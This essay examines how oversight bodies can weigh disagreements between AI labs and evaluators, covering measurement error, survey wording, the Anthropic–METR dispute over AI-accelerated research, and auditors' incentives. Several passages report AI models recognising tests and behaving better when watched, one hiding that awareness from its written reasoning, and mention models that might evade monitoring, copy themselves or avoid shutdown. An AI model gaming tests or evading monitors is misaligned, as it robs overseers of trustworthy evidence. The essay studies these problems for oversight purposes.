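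A tenfold gap between two time horizons can mean more or less depending on how long the horizons are. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

Some gaps are too wide to be plausibly explained by noise. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google published for their own employees' work, all at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Most of that gap probably comes from measuring different things, since METR's original tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check, while employees'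 work is messier.

Results also vary with the instructions and tools that testers give a model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws, and 71% after other researchers changed the set-up. An evaluator can measure some of this variation by running the test with several wordings of the prompt and reporting the spread of the results.

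### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves better when it notices a test, the results contain an error that extra runs cannot reduce. In March 2025, Apollo Research (2025) reported that Claude 3.7 mentioned being tested in up to 33% of runs of one version of a test. It may have noticed more often, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it. Models have since become better at recognising tests. In November 2026, Girit, Hariharan and Shor used AI agents to explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, in a study summarised in METR's *Notes*. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because an environment looks fake. Recognition is also becoming harder to detect. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's Mythos model behaved as if it knew about a test but left no trace of this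 in its written reasoning.

Two honest evaluators could get very different results from such a model. Suppose it misbehaves in 10% of runs when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested, and never when it does. If it recognises one evaluator's test 90% of the time and the other's more realistic test 30% of the time, they will find misbehaviour in 1% and 7% of runs. With 500 runs each, the Birge ratio is about 5. With 2,000 runs each, it would be about 10, because the error bars shrink while the gap stays the same. Both evaluators correctly measured how often the model misbehaved in their own tests, but an official who saw only the ratio might conclude that one of them had made a mistake.

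Comparing a model's test results with its behaviour in ordinary use can show whether it behaves better in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, adversarial audits, and monitoring during training and deployment. A model that misbehaves much more often in deployment than in tests may be recognising the tests.

### How the wording of a question changes the answer

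People's estimates also depend on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from late 2023. It asked some of them when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, and asked others how likely this was within certain numbers of years. The first group's answer was 17 years, while the second group's answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years. Respondents were randomly assigned to the two questions, so a real difference of opinion between the groups is unlikely to explain the gap.

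Asking about occupations instead of tasks had an even larger effect. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every *task* by 2047, and a 50% chance that they would be able to take over every *occupation* by 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues could not fully explain the difference, and they note that some respondents may have understood the questions differently.

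Separate research on the public by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, found a more extreme example. Laypeople put the risk of human extinction at about 5% or about 1 in 15 million depending on how the question was worded, a difference of nearly six orders of magnitude. Laypeople have less to base their answers on than specialists do, so this is weak evidence of how much wording would change a lab safety team's estimates. It does show that a number can depend almost entirely on the question when people have no settled view.

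Ordinary error bars do not include these effects, because everyone in a survey group sees the same wording. An oversight body should therefore ask every party its question in the same words and format. If it has time, it can ask each party twice, once for a percentage and once for odds such as "1 in 5,000". A party whose two answers differ by a factor of ten has an error of at least that size.

### When only two parties report, or neither gives a number

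Most disputes over AI models involve one lab and one evaluator. With two estimates, the Birge ratio is simply the gap divided by its expected size:

Birge ratio = |estimate 1 − estimate 2| / √(standard error 1² + standard error 2²)

The calculation still works with only a few parties, but it often misses a problem. Suppose every party's error bars are half as wide as they should be, and an official raises a concern only when the parties disagree so much that chance would produce the gap less than 5% of the time. The official would notice the problem about 90% of the time with ten parties, 47% with three and 33% with two. A low ratio between a lab and an evaluator is therefore weak evidence that either has judged its errors correctly.

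Refinements of the method don't help much with so few estimates. *A simple tool for weighted averaging of inconsistent data sets* (2024) gives a Bayesian version of the ratio, but it needs at least four estimates. According to *Bayesian and Monte Carlo approaches to estimating uncertainty* (2025), the ordinary ratio is also unreliable in small samples, and a single outlier can greatly inflate it. With two parties, nobody can tell which is the outlier. A third assessment, based on different data, would be more useful than further analysis of the first two.

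Verbal assessments such as "low" and "very low" have no standard errors, so we can't calculate whether the difference between them exceeds measurement error. As with the wording of thresholds, two parties may also use different words for the same probability or the same word for different probabilities.

Asking for a number and a range helps only if the parties say what the range means. Suppose a lab puts a risk at 0.1% and an evaluator puts it at 1%, and each says it could be wrong by a factor of three. If the factor of three is one standard error on a logarithmic scale, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in seven. If each party is instead 95% sure that the truth lies within its range, chance would do so only about four times in a thousand.

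## Tracing the disagreement to what each party knows

When two assessments differ by more than chance can explain, one party may have seen evidence that the other has not. This is nearly always true of a lab and an evaluator. It should be the easiest kind of real disagreement to resolve, since the party with the evidence can share it. But a lab can also use private data as an excuse, answering almost any objection by implying that the data is reassuring, so an oversight body needs a way to check such claims.

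### How to test for unshared evidence

The oversight body can first ask each party to list the evidence behind its estimate. It can then record who has seen each item in full, who has seen only a summary and who has not seen it. Any item that only one party has seen could explain the gap between the estimates.

The list has to cover unpublished evidence as well as the redacted passages in a published report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 report contained no specific redactions that the company wanted METR to comment on. But Anthropic's report still relied heavily on evidence that the public could not see, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

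The next step is to write down both parties' probabilities, share one item and ask both parties again. Percentages are a poor measure of how much the gap has closed, because Bayes' rule multiplies odds. It is better to divide the higher party's odds by the lower party's and compare the logarithms of that ratio:

share of gap closed = 1 − ln(ratio of odds after) / ln(ratio of odds before)

In a hypothetical case, a lab gives a model a 1% chance of being high-risk and an evaluator gives it 20%, so the evaluator's odds are about 25 times the lab's. After the lab shares its incident logs, the evaluator drops to 5% and the lab stays at 1%, so the evaluator's odds are now about 5 times the lab's. Sharing the logs closed about half of the gap in log odds, and something else must explain the rest.

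When a lab shares its logs with an evaluator, the lab's own risk estimate should stay the same, because the lab has already read them. If its estimate changes, the lab has either learned something from the evaluator's reaction or given in to pressure, and the oversight body should ask which. If the evaluator becomes more worried after reading the logs, the lab's summary of them was probably too reassuring, and the lab's other summaries deserve less trust.

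When the oversight body cannot see a lab's confidential evidence, the evaluator can still state what it would have believed from public information alone and what it believes after seeing everything. A move from 30% to 60% implies a likelihood ratio of 3.5. An official who started at 10% could apply that ratio and arrive at 28%. The official would have to trust the evaluator's reading of the evidence, but would not have to adopt the evaluator's starting estimate.

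### Two versions of one estimate

A dispute about the pace of research at Anthropic shows how much a disagreement can depend on what each party has seen. In the risk report it published on 14 August 2026, the company said AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported the same day that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code for Anthropic's products and internal systems.

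METR read a private version of the report, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic then added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from other figures in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

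The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to the threshold. A reader of the private version might reasonably have put the chance that research had doubled in speed at about 40%. Someone who had seen only the public version had no reason to go nearly that high, because the same sentence would have been true if research had sped up by a factor of 1.3.

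### What METR saw and concluded

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

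| Evidence | Anthropic | METR | The public, by 10 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores of released models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test scores of unreleased models | Yes | Yes | From 5 November, on a combined index |
| Estimates of algorithmic progress | Yes | Yes | Redacted |
| Details of bottlenecks and forecasts | Yes | Yes | Redacted |
| Hands-on use of unreleased models | Yes | No | No |
| How computing power was split between capabilities and safety | Yes | No | No |

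METR did not ask to use the unreleased models. It had planned to check the split of computing power, but Anthropic dropped that part of the project midway, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

METR published its assessment on 5 November. Most of the team, but not all, judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

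The main public evidence was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

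Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

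Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the one it could publish, but METR's range for the size of the speed-up suggests otherwise. The public benchmark analysis gave 1.1 to 2.9, and after seeing all the evidence METR still considered 1.3 to 3 unsurprising. Conclusive evidence would have narrowed that range much more. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

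The redactions probably matter more for METR's other conclusions. Readers can examine the benchmark figures and judge whether 1.9 is reasonable, but almost nobody outside can check whether AI caused 80% of the acceleration or whether a bottleneck lies ahead. Those two questions also have more bearing on what happens next.

### What an outsider could have inferred at each date

Before the August report, outsiders had little evidence except what Anthropic published about its code output. Kwa, a METR researcher, used such figures to estimate how much faster AI had made the company's researchers. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion. Code output is weak evidence of that speedup because nobody outside the company knows how much of the code improves the next model.

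On 14 August an outsider could infer that AI was helping noticeably and that Anthropic did not believe its research had doubled in speed. The report gave no good reason to choose between a speedup of 1.3 times and one of 1.9 times, and test scores of public models would not have settled it either. Mowshowitz notes that anyone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady pace. That argument is hard to defend once the unreleased models are included. An oversight body that could request only one thing in August should therefore have asked for the unreleased models' scores, along with the dates when most employees could start using them.

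In late September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. This ruled out the lower part of the range, so a careful reader could have guessed that the speed-up was between 1.5 and 2.

In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is double the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, and that the increase must plausibly come from AI. Because expected progress also counts, an outsider who read the filing could tell that Anthropic thought it was very close to the threshold, but not whether it was describing its current models or its next ones.

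After METR published on 5 November, an outsider who trusted METR could put the chance that the pace had at least doubled at roughly 50%. The private August report might already have justified 40%. A reader of the public report who had started at 15% would have had to revise much more than a reader of the private one, even though Anthropic and METR had the information behind most of that difference all along.

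METR also published its review of the August risk report that day. It thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold with the models of 15 July, so three more months of progress can't fully explain the difference between "not yet" in August and "about twice" in November.

Cotra had not worked on her colleagues' assessment or seen the unredacted text. She concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, and then estimated how much AI must be speeding up individual researchers. Progress comes from both more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates that they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

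Finding better algorithms also takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of the improvement in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty about the starting figures, Cotra estimates that the required speedup is a factor of 4 to 9, or about 10 once new ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff had estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

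That match is less impressive than it looks, because METR's range for the speed-up in overall progress runs from 1.3 to 3 times. If algorithms used to supply half to two-thirds of progress, and overall progress is now 1.3 times as fast rather than twice as fast, the same method implies that researchers work 2.1 to 2.6 times as fast. If overall progress is three times as fast, it implies that they work 16 to 25 times as fast. METR treated the staff polls as very loose evidence.

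Anthropic then announced, in an amended filing on 10 November, that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on models it had yet to build, so outsiders learned something about its expectations but almost nothing new about the models already in use.

### Whose view moved

Anthropic's assessment went from "not yet" in August to "may imminently meet" and then to "met". METR moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration before the investigation. The team expected faster progress after it got to see more, though companies often suggest that outsiders would worry less if they could see more.

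Anthropic's final step took about a week, and the pace of its research is unlikely to have changed much in that time. Anthropic probably also knew METR's findings already, because it had to read the assessment to redact it. The change more likely came from a decision about how to apply the threshold than from new evidence, although nothing Anthropic has published settles this.

Anthropic and METR never disagreed much about the speed-up itself. An indicator in Anthropic's private report implied a speed-up of 1.97, and METR's estimate was about 2. Most of the gap the public saw was between the public and private versions of Anthropic's assessment.

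The choice of baseline may explain some of the remaining disagreement. METR compared current progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, and acknowledged that Anthropic may have been unusually slow for part of that period. The threshold instead uses the *fastest* sustained rate from before AI contributed much. If that rate was 20% above METR's baseline, METR's figure of 2 becomes about 1.7 when measured against the threshold's baseline. Anthropic could then accept METR's estimate and still say it expected a doubling but had not observed one.

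### The case for and against the redactions

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. Brinsa reports that he acknowledged the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

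METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it. It complained that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Anthropic's argument against disclosure is reasonable for details of its training methods. A rival could use them to build dangerous models sooner, so disclosing them could increase the risk that the disclosure was meant to help people understand. The argument is much weaker for the uncertainty that the August report left out. Learning that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and might be too low would not help a rival train a better model. The argument also does not justify withholding the evidence from an oversight body that would keep it confidential, since officials are not competitors.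 Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full report.

### When people share everything and still disagree

Sharing helped in the Anthropic case because there was private data to share. In many arguments about AI risk, both sides have read the same papers and used the same public models but still disagree.

The Forecasting Research Institute studied such a disagreement in April and May 2023 through an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they differ. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The two groups disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The concerned participants were all specialists in relevant fields, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters,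 people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is the journal account of this work. The participants exchanged their strongest arguments and practised seeing the question from the other side. They also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about the risk by 2100.

Their estimates hardly moved. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The concerned group's odds were about 333 times the sceptics' before the project and about 208 times afterwards. By the measure used above, weeks of discussion closed 8% of the gap.

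The groups disagreed mostly about the longer term, including how quickly AI would transform the world and whether people would have time to respond. Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the gap. The groups also disagreed about what counts as good evidence. The concerned participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, whereas the sceptics distrusted such arguments and wanted strong evidence before predicting something that had never happened. Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main problem, since many participants spent dozens of hours on the project and could explain the other side's position.

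The groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. Some of the original dispute may therefore have been about timing. But the broader question also included less extreme harms, so the longer time frame may not fully explain why the gap was smaller.

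One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an evaluator then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

Resolving a crux does little, on average, to narrow a disagreement unless the two sides expect different answers. Suppose the concerned side puts the chance of such a finding at 60%, and would move its risk estimate to 30% if it happened and 5% if it did not. The sceptical side puts the chance at 10%, and would move its estimate to 1% or 0.02%. These numbers are invented, but they average out to today's estimates of 20% and 0.12%. The gap between the two sides, now about 20 points, would grow to 29 if an evaluator made the finding and shrink to 5 if none did. The sceptics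 therefore expect it to shrink to about 7 points on average, while the concerned side expects it to stay at about 19.

If both sides had agreed on the chance of the finding, the expected gap between their estimates would have equaled the current gap, because each side's estimate already averages over the two possible answers. An oversight body choosing an experiment to settle a dispute should therefore first ask both parties to predict the result. If their predictions match, the experiment may still reveal a lot about the model, but nobody should expect it to narrow the disagreement.

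The study is a limited guide to disputes between labs and evaluators. It was small, and the researchers chose participants because they disagreed strongly, which may have made them unusually hard to persuade. The participants were also arguing about an event as far off as 2100, whereas a lab and an evaluator who disagree about an existing model can often run a test within weeks.

### Whether knowing the arguments makes a difference

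Some experts may disagree about AI risk because they have never encountered the other side's arguments. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe). The experts fell into two broad groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Overall, 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

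Many of the experts did not know basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

People who are already worried about AI risk have more reason to read about safety, so those who have read more could be more worried even if reading changed nobody's mind. The adversarial collaboration is some evidence for that explanation, because its sceptics studied the arguments at length and barely changed their views. But they had joined as committed sceptics, and an engineer at a lab who had never met the idea might react differently. An oversight body can test this easily by giving both parties the same short list of arguments and asking for their risk estimates before and after.

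### Different starting points and different readings

Two parties that have seen the same evidence can disagree because they started from different priors or because they interpret the evidence differently. An official can tell these apart by asking each party for its likelihood ratio as well as its conclusion.

Suppose a lab and an evaluator both estimate a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. Six months of monitoring then turn up no serious incidents. The lab thinks this record is five times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous, so it lowers its estimate to 2.2%. The evaluator suspects that a dangerous model would avoid detection and thinks the record is only 1.2 times as likely if the model is safe, so it lowers its estimate to 8.5%. Their estimates now differ by a factor of nearly four because they disagree about how good the monitoring is. The lab could test the monitoring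 by planting bad behaviour and seeing how much of it the monitors catch.

Different priors are harder to deal with. Suppose both groups in the adversarial collaboration learned of an event that they agreed was ten times as likely if AI was going to cause a catastrophe as if it was not. The concerned group would go from 20% to 71% and the sceptics from 0.12% to 1.2%. They would have interpreted the event in the same way, and the ratio between their odds would still be 208. But the gap between their probabilities would grow from 20 percentage points to 70, so an observer might think the event had driven them apart.

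Enough shared evidence would eventually bring both groups to the same side of the question, but raising the sceptics from 0.12% to above 50% would take about ten independent pieces of evidence that each doubled the odds. When a technology is moving fast, an oversight body may not be able to wait for that much evidence. It can instead ask each party where its prior came from. An official can check a prior based on how often earlier models caused harm, and if one party cannot point to anything similar, the official has a reason to give its prior less weight.

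## Allowing for each party's incentives

A lab and an evaluator may still disagree after sharing their evidence and agreeing on definitions. Each also has something to gain or lose from what an official decides. These incentives affect how likely each party would be to make the same report if it were false, and therefore how much the report should change anyone's view, but they do not make either report wrong.

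### What a biased report is worth

A hypothetical lab calls the risk "low" for 99% of its low-risk models and 90% of its high-risk ones, and gives warnings for the rest. A reassurance therefore multiplies the odds that a model is high-risk by 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91, while a warning multiplies them by 0.10 / 0.01, or 10. An official who starts with a 5% probability of high risk should move to 4.6% after a reassurance and 34% after a warning.

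Because this lab is biased toward reassurance, its reassurance is almost worthless as evidence, but its warning is strong evidence. An official who asked only whether the lab was trustworthy would miss this difference.

The warning is a *statement against interest*, a report that harms the party making it. US courts admit some second-hand statements that would have harmed the speaker for a similar reason, which is that people seldom say such things unless they believe them. Such statements can still be wrong. If 50 of 1,000 models are high-risk, this lab will correctly warn about five of them and falsely warn about nine or ten others.

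The strength of the warning depends on that 1% false alarm rate. Suppose the lab also stood to gain from warnings and gave them for 5% of its low-risk models. A warning would then multiply the odds of high risk by 2 instead of 10, and the official's estimate of the probability that the model is high-risk would be 9.5%. So before treating a statement as against the speaker's interest, an official should ask who benefits if people believe it.

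Whether a statement goes against a company's interests can depend on the audience. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. A regulator could read this as an admission, but the announcement appeared in a securities filing, and investors may be pleased to hear that a company's research is speeding up. METR's finding that progress had roughly doubled in speed is ambiguous in the same way. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the company broadly agreed with that finding. Companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors, which is a better reason to believe the filing.

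### When interested parties reveal the truth

Economists have worked out how much a decision-maker can learn from people who want a particular decision. The best-known result comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which studied an expert who can say anything without penalty and whose statements cannot be checked.

Suppose a model needs some level of precaution between 0 and 100, with every level equally likely. The lab knows the level, and the official wants to require exactly that much. The lab always prefers a requirement 10 points lower. If the official believed any exact number the lab reported, the lab would report 10 points below the true level. The official would learn to add the 10 points back, and the lab would then subtract more, so the official could no longer learn anything from an exact number.

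Two broad statements can still be credible. The lab says "low" if its model needs less than 70 and "high" if it needs more, and the official chooses the middle of the reported range, 35 or 85. A lab whose model needs exactly 70 would like the official to choose 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85. The lab prefers 35 if its model needs less than 70 and 85 if it needs more, so it has no reason to lie.

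The lab could credibly make three different statements if it wanted only 5 points less than the official did, but if it wanted 25 points less, the official would learn nothing from anything the lab said.

AI oversight only partly fits this model. As in the model, an official often can't check a lab's verdict. White, for example, refused to give the committee METR's unredacted report, while accepting that this made METR's work hard to verify. But false statements can damage a lab's reputation or land it in court, so a lab can communicate more than the model allows. The model also assumes that the official knows the size of the lab's bias, which nobody does. I would draw only the modest lesson that a lab's "low" may cover a wide range, and that an official learns little more from an exact figure unless data comes with it.

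*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers a party that can hide evidence but can't fake it. If an official knows that a lab ran ten tests and the lab publishes seven, the official can assume that the other three went badly, because the lab would have published good results. A lab that expects this reasoning will publish everything except its worst result, and the official will know that the missing result is the worst one.

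A less sophisticated official, who takes the seven results at face value, needs competition between the parties. Milgrom and Roberts showed that this competition can work if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Whenever the official is about to make a mistake, a party that would lose from it must have the evidence to correct it.

Neither route works well for AI at present. For scepticism to work, the official has to know that the missing evidence exists and that the lab had no innocent reason to hide it. METR helps with the first condition, because it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. But trade secrecy is an innocent reason to hide evidence. If a lab withholds 90% of its unfavourable results and 60% of its favourable ones, a withheld result has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 in favour of bad news. Competition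 fails because rival labs would publish another lab's bad results but don't have them, and METR has seen some of the evidence but isn't allowed to publish it.

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked why a court might prefer a lawyer for each side to one neutral investigator. Suppose an investigator's pay can depend only on the final decision. If the investigator finds strong evidence both for and against a release, the two cancel out and the official leaves things as they are, just as if the investigator had found nothing. Any bonus that rewards a full search in this case would therefore also reward not searching at all. Two advocates, each of whom earns more if their side wins, both have a reason to search, but each may hide evidence that helps the other side.

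This works best when both advocates have similar resources and access. A lab can assign many employees to argue for release, but nobody with comparable access has the job of arguing against it. Evaluators aim to be neutral. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an association of evaluation organisations, rules out any payment that depends on an evaluator's findings. That is sensible, since a lab that paid for favourable findings would be hiring a second advocate. But an oversight body that wants to hear the full case against a release may have to assign a separate team to argue it.

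### Paying auditors differently

The best experimental evidence on evaluators' incentives comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

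The rules already included safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system. They took 473 plants and randomly assigned about half of them to it for two years. It changed four things:

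- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning and typically ten days later.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, in which plants chose and paid their auditors, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and the reported readings bunched just below it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firms reported more honestly when the plant didn't choose and pay them. Plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest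 plants made most of the reductions.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors. An important difference with AI is that nobody can check an estimate of catastrophic risk ten days later, the way a second team can measure the chemicals in a plant's wastewater again.

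A lab usually chooses its own evaluators, and sometimes pays them. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks for a fair market rate, refuses payment that depends on the outcome, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's evaluation. These rules would not remove an evaluator's wish to be hired again, which Duflo and colleagues considered a major reason for lenient audits. METR takes no fees but still needs labs to give it access, so it has a similar reason to keep them happy.

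The repeat measurements would be the easiest for an oversight body to copy. It could have another team rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests. Such checks may soon matter more, because California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, as Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. If labs choose and pay the auditors, these laws could recreate the market that failed in Gujarat.

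Officials can also check whether labs' figures bunch just under their thresholds, as the readings did below the limit. A single figure just under a threshold, such as Anthropic's private estimate in August, proves nothing, but if many labs' figures kept landing there, officials would have good reason to suspect the measurements.

### Who sponsors drug studies

There is more evidence from medicine, but it is less conclusive. In the Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by sponsor. Industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable efficacy results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions.

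The sponsored studies did not look worse on most standard checks of quality, such as how they assigned patients to treatments. They did slightly better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often.

These comparisons are observational, so companies may simply be sponsoring trials of products they have good reason to think will work. They may also compare a new drug with too low a dose of an old one, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. A checklist of good methods would miss both. Similarly, an AI lab can steer an evaluator away from the test that matters, and the evaluator can then run a different test perfectly.

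An official can't work out how much to discount a favourable result just from knowing that sponsorship makes such results 27% more common. If half of all drugs work, and independent studies favour 70% of those that work and 30% of those that don't, a favourable study has a likelihood ratio of 2.3. If sponsorship raises both rates by 27%, to 89% and 38%, the ratio is still 2.3, though unfavourable studies become more informative. If the extra favourable studies all concern drugs that don't work, the rate for those drugs rises from 30% to 57% and the ratio falls to 1.2. An official therefore needs to know how often a lab's bias leads it to give reassurance about *dangerous* models.

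### Labs' reassurances and warnings

Labs have reason to reassure people, since doing so protects their sales and releases. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents where Claude had hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from the letter.

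Critics argue that AI labs' warnings about risk also serve the labs' commercial interests. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that large US labs are warning of risk just as cheaper, downloadable Chinese models erode their commercial advantage. Strict rules could burden small competitors more than large ones, and limits on downloadable models would fall heavily on the Chinese companies. A warning that a model is dangerous also advertises how capable it is.

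The timing is weak evidence for this charge, because labs would also warn more in 2026 if their models had become more dangerous. It is more useful to look at how much a lab would give up by making each warning. A lab gives up little when it calls for rules that mainly bind its competitors, and more when it delays its own model while they carry on.

In October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a critic, Nathan Calvin, with a list of safety measures that had cost the company money. Amodei acknowledged that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, but thinks that other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to act in several cases.

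Some items on the list are better evidence than others. Anthropic's support for export controls is weak evidence of how dangerous it thinks AI is, because the controls hold back its Chinese competitors. Its strict filters on biological questions are stronger evidence, because they can turn away paying customers and don't hinder other labs. But fear of lawsuits might also explain the filters.

Calvin's own list included Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power and its decision to drop unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei replied that the company has far more influence on the rest of the industry if it is at the frontier. Anthropic might therefore buy the computing power whether it thought the risk was high or low, in which case the purchase is hardly evidence either way.

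If a lab takes measures that hurt its business, that shows at most that it believes its warnings. The lab could still be wrong, and an official has to use the evidence about the models to judge whether it is.

### Whether evaluators are independent

Evaluators face pressure both to understate and to overstate risk. They need access to the labs' models, and some of their staff have friends at the labs or might want to work there, which favours leniency. But their work matters more if the risk is high, and people who are worried about AI are more likely to take these jobs and to donate to evaluators.

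In September 2026 Amodei compared embedded evaluators such as METR to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that METR works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to recuse itself.

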